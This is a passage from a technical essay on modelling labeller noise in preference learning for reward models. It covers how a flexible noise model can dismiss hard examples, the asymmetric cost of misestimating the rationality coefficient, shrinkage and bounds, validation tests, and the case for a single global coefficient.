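Finally, the researcher must know the reward gap. If the reward function can give the two groups different gaps, then gaps of 1.5 and 0.5 with β = 1 for both groups fit the data just as well as separate values of β. Calibration queries with known gaps avoid this problem, as does a reward function simple enough that both groups have to share its weights.

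### Noise models that explain away hard examples

Parameter count is a poor measure of the complexity of the function a neural network learns, since a network with millions of weights can still learn a smooth function. The problems with flexible noise models are better documented in regression, where a network predicts a number and a variance for each input.

In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error alone learned the curve in 100,000 updates. A network that also predicted the variance still fit poorly after 10 million updates, and changing the optimiser, settings or architecture didn't help.

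The cause is the way the predicted variance enters the gradient. For a target y, a predicted mean m and a predicted variance s², the loss and its derivative are

$$\ell = \tfrac12\log s^2 + \frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial m} = \frac{m-y}{s^2}$$

Early in training, the network fits roughly a straight line and sets the variance to match the errors. Errors above and below the line cancel, so the fit is locally stable. When the network begins to fit one part of the curve, the variance there shrinks and the gradients grow. Parts that still fit badly keep a high variance and lose influence on training.

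The imbalance can be large. Where the prediction is a flat line through part of the wave, the typical error is about 0.28 and the variance about 0.08. Where the fit is good, the error is 0.01 and the variance 0.0001. A well-fitted point then has a gradient of about 100 and a badly fitted one about 3.5, although the badly fitted point is where the prediction still needs to improve. Seitzer and colleagues describe the weighting as a change in how often training samples each point. In their example, the effective probability of sampling a point from the badly fitted region fell from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

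The same thing happened on data about objects sliding and colliding. The network fitted the easy cases very accurately and assigned high uncertainty to a fraction of the rest. Seitzer and colleagues found that these neglected points were the most important, because they recorded the physical interactions.

Their remedy multiplies each point's loss by s^{2α} and treats that factor as a constant during training. (They call the exponent β, but it is unrelated to the rationality coefficient.) At α = 0 this is the usual loss, and at α = 1 the gradient for the mean is the same as under squared error. The best compromise was generally α = 0.5, which makes the two gradients in the example equal. They add that the right setting depends on the task, because a high predicted variance may indicate either real noise or a difficult case that the network should learn.

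Regularisation, which penalises complicated functions, doesn't reliably prevent such failures. If the mean function is flexible enough to pass through every data point, the likelihood can grow without limit as the variance shrinks. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) shows that even a tiny penalty on the mean network can cause the opposite failure, where the best fit is a constant mean and all the variation is treated as noise. Its analysis, which uses methods from physics, finds a sharp boundary between the two extremes when regularisation is weak. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) finds both sharp and smooth transitions, and its numerical solutions match the qualitative behaviour of real networks. A small change in a penalty can therefore change how much of the variation is treated as signal, so a researcher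 who tries only one setting may be misled.

#### The same failure with choices

Choice data differ from regression data in two ways. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood can't grow without limit as it can in regression. But treating an answer as a coin flip adds at most ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) to the loss, whereas the penalty for raising the variance in regression keeps growing, so a model is penalized less for dismissing a choice as noise than for dismissing a measurement.

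Suppose 88% of labellers choose the better answer on one category of technical question, but the reward function currently ranks the worse answer higher. The best non-negative rationality coefficient β for these questions is then zero, because any positive β would predict that most labellers choose the worse answer. If the algorithm finds the best β before each update of the reward function, the gap between the two answers' rewards stops changing, and a category with fairly reliable labels looks like pure noise.

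Updating both together is safer. Let p be the share of labels that favour the better answer. For small gradient steps of equal size η on Δ and log β, the changes are

$$d\Delta = \eta\,\beta\big(p-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big), \qquad d\log\beta = \eta\,\beta\,\Delta\big(p-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big)$$

The second is Δ times the first. Starting from Δ₀ and β₀, this gives

$$\beta = \beta_0\,\exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2-\Delta_0^2}{2}\right)$$

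β is lowest when the gap crosses zero. If the initial gap is −1 and β starts at 1, it falls only to 0.61, so the reward function recovers quickly. From −3, it falls to 0.011, and learning becomes very slow just when it is most needed. A high learning rate for the noise model makes this worse. FA-DPO's warm-up reduces the risk by giving the language model a head start, as long as the head start points the right way.

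If training penalises large rewards but not large coefficients, it can reduce the penalty by halving every reward and doubling every β, without changing the predictions. The penalty then does not help determine how much of the data is noise.

### The cost of a wrong coefficient

Errors in β are not equally costly in both directions. With a true β of 1 and a known gap of 1, the extra loss per label is:

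| Size of the error | β too low | β too high |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.026 | 0.083 |
| Factor of 4 | 0.061 | 0.51 |
| Factor of 10 | 0.089 | 2.11 |

Underestimating β adds at most 0.11 nats to the log loss here, because at worst the model treats the answers as coin flips, whereas overestimating β can increase the loss without limit.

Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulation. They explain it with two results in addition to the exponential penalty on the true reward. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any assumed β, so underestimating β does not rule it out. A higher assumed β also concentrates belief on fewer reward functions, which makes the system overconfident when the answers contain mistakes. Their user study doesn't test the asymmetry, because it compared a fitted β only with β = 1.

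In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) also found that deliberately underestimating β worked best when there was little data. They simulated demonstrators at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and trained their method on each while assuming each of the four β values in turn. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, and measured how closely the learned policy matched the probability that the demonstrator gave to the best action. With more data, assuming the right β mattered more, though a slight underestimate still looked safer than an overestimate. The experiments used only gridworlds, and each demonstrator had a constant β.

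It makes sense that guessing a low β helps a Bayesian method like this one when there is little data. The method starts from a prior belief about the reward, and a low β weakens the evidence, so a few mistaken actions can't move the estimate far from the prior.

Underestimating β isn't always safe. In one experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, the system also chose which type of feedback to request from a simulated person who was very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A default β of 1 undervalued the comparisons, and using the right β was especially important for choosing requests. Fitting β helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or fixated on extreme moments, but not with those who were too optimistic about what would happen, because their best-fitting β changed from one reward function to another.

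The advice to guess low needs a further qualification when coefficients depend on the query. Both studies applied a single low β to all of a demonstrator's actions or all answers of one type, and limited the rewards with a prior or a fixed set of candidates. If the reward is free to grow, lowering β fourfold for one kind of query makes the implied reward gaps four times larger only for those queries, which changes the trade-offs. Lowering β for every query mostly changes the scale of the reward. A cautious researcher should therefore lower the overall level more readily than the coefficients of particular queries.

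A rough estimate of β can still be useful. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, the fitted β did nearly as well as the true one, even though it came from only 20 calibration answers, five for each of four known reward functions. For comparisons with βΔ near 1, 20 answers give a standard error of about 0.5 in log β, or a factor of 1.6 in either direction.

### Keeping the noise model small

The simplest protection against overfitting is to use few features. Khorasani and colleagues tried estimating the noise scale from the prompt alone and from 388 features describing the prompt and both responses. In four matched comparisons on 800 prompts, using the larger set changed the win rate against DPO by between −0.3 and +1.9 percentage points, well within the margin of error. A feature, such as the amount of text a labeller must read, should plausibly affect the labeller's reliability and preferably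 not the reward.

Shrinkage allows more detail without trusting every estimate fully. Suppose log β varies between groups of queries with standard deviation τ, and a group's own estimate has standard error SE. The best compromise moves from the global value towards the group's estimate by the fraction

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\text{SE}^2}$$

With τ = 0.5 and βΔ = 1, the fraction is about a third for a group with 10 labels and 80% for one with 81, so small groups stay near the global value while large ones keep most of their difference from it. The researcher also has to estimate τ from the data, and should let it fall to zero if the groups differ no more than they would by chance.

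A penalty on (log β)² has the same effect in training, but only if it is strong enough. UNM-DPO penalizes the squared log of the scale with a weight of 0.01. If one reads the loss as a likelihood, that weight corresponds to a τ of about 5.6, which would permit differences of several hundredfold. The limits of ½ and 2 must therefore provide nearly all the constraint on the scale. An ablation on 800 prompts, in which every version kept the limits, supports this. The 8-billion-parameter model won 65.3% of comparisons with the full method, 65.4% without the fixed geometric mean, and 64.6% without either the fixed mean or the penalty.

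Bounding β limits the harm from a poorly fitted coefficient. If the true β is 1, a coefficient between ½ and 2 adds at most 0.083 nats to the expected loss per label at a reward gap of 1. Bounds also ensure that every comparison continues to influence the reward function. With one label per query and β free within that range, a pair that the reward function ranks wrongly by 2 gets β = ½. The gradient with respect to the reward gap then has magnitude 0.37, compared with 0.88 at β = 1 and zero if β has no lower limit. However, bounds also exclude some real differences in noise, since β = ½ is still too high for queries on which labellers are guessing at random.

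Held-out fitting, as in UNM-DPO's five folds, prevents the noise model from treating a question as easy just because a model has memorised its mistaken label. However, if the held-out model has not learned a subject, the noise model still treats the resulting errors as noise.

Pooling by category needs the fewest assumptions about the shape of β(q), and the researcher can merge any category with too few labels. It works well if difficulty follows the categories, but questions within a category can vary considerably. Two medical questions, for example, may have little in common except the subject.

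None of these measures supplies the missing information about the gap, so a stable estimate may still be a stable mistake.

### Testing whether the noise model helps

The most direct test is the likelihood of new labels. The researcher holds out whole prompts, since other answers to the same prompt would leak information, and fits the reward on the rest twice, once jointly with the noise model and once with a global β. A noise model can be worth using well before there are enough held-out labels to confirm that it helps. In the example with coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5, the difference in loss between the two models has a standard deviation of about 0.21 per label, so a gain of 0.024 reaches two standard errors only with about 320 held-out labels. With coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9, reaching two standard errors takes about 8,000.

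The test set must also be separate from the data used to choose the model, because the best of several noisy results is usually an overestimate. Khorasani and colleagues compared eight ways of learning the scale on 400 prompts and picked the one whose answers had the largest average reward advantage over DPO's. The advantage was 1.30 on those prompts and 0.37 on 800 new ones.

Likelihood gives one number for the whole dataset, while calibration by difficulty shows where the model goes wrong. The researcher groups held-out queries by predicted difficulty and compares the predicted and actual rates of agreement in each group. In the two-group example, the global model looks perfectly calibrated overall because it predicts 72% agreement and people agree 72% of the time, but the actual rates are 82% in one group and 62% in the other. Grouping queries by the estimated gap as well helps show whether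 the errors come from difficulty or from the logistic curve having the wrong shape. Good calibration in every group still doesn't show that β is right, because an error in the gap can cancel an error in β.

Parameter recovery tests whether the fitting procedure can return a known reward and β(q). The researcher invents both, uses them to simulate labels for the real queries, with as many labels as in the real data, and fits the model to the result. One simulation should use a constant β. If the procedure finds large differences in reliability there too, finding them in the real data is weak evidence that they exist. Other simulations should break the model's assumptions, for instance by having people judge by length on hard queries, because recovery under ideal conditions shows only that the code works and that the data could be sufficient.

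In a shuffled-β control, the researcher randomly reassigns the fitted coefficients to queries and retrains the final model to test whether the link between coefficients and queries matters. Shuffling only among prompts of the same length or subject tests whether the model has learned anything beyond that attribute. Horter and colleagues used random coefficients, which is similar to such a control.

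Each of these comparisons needs several training runs. When Khorasani and colleagues repeated three early versions of their method with a second random seed, the win rates changed by at most 0.7 points. That is reassuring about the win rates of a small model, but the average reward advantage at least doubled in all three cases.

### The case for a single coefficient

A global β is wrong for almost any real group of labellers, but that alone is a weak reason to replace it. In the two-group example, ignoring a threefold difference in reliability loses 0.024 nats per label, and using a badly estimated coefficient can easily lose more.

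For many purposes, the error does not affect what the system does, because picking the best of several answers to a prompt requires only a ranking. If all the answer pairs for a prompt share one noise scale and the reward function can fit each prompt separately, the scale changes the size of the reward gaps but not the order of the answers.

The experiments also give little reason to expect a large benefit. FA-DPO's large gains came on data with artificially flipped labels. The learned scale in UNM-DPO beat a proper control, but nobody has tested it against shuffled scales. Khorasani and colleagues leave comparisons at equal compute to future work. The money spent on pilot models might have paid for a second annotator to check the doubtful labels.

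A constant flip rate also provides much of the protection that people want from a more elaborate model. In the worst case in the table of errors, where the assumed β is ten times too high, adding ε = 0.05 reduces the extra loss from 2.11 nats to 0.26. A constant rate takes one parameter, needs no features, and cannot learn to dismiss the labels on a particular subject. Its mistakes are also easier to anticipate, because a developer can judge whether 5% is plausible but can hardly check a network that assigns a different reliability to each of 20,000 prompts.

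The argument is weakest when reliability varies with something the reward is supposed to measure. If labellers find accuracy harder to judge than brevity, a global β undervalues accuracy, and collecting more of the same labels reduces the variance of the estimate without removing this bias. Suppose the researcher has calibration queries with a known gap of 1, and β is 2 for brevity and 0.5 for accuracy. By the same approximation as before, about ten calibration labels of each kind are enough for the estimated trade-off to beat one that ignores the fourfold difference, though with so few labels the estimates would need bounds. If the coefficients differ by only 20%, the researcher needs about 300 labels of each kind, and the global coefficient is the better choice with fewer than that.
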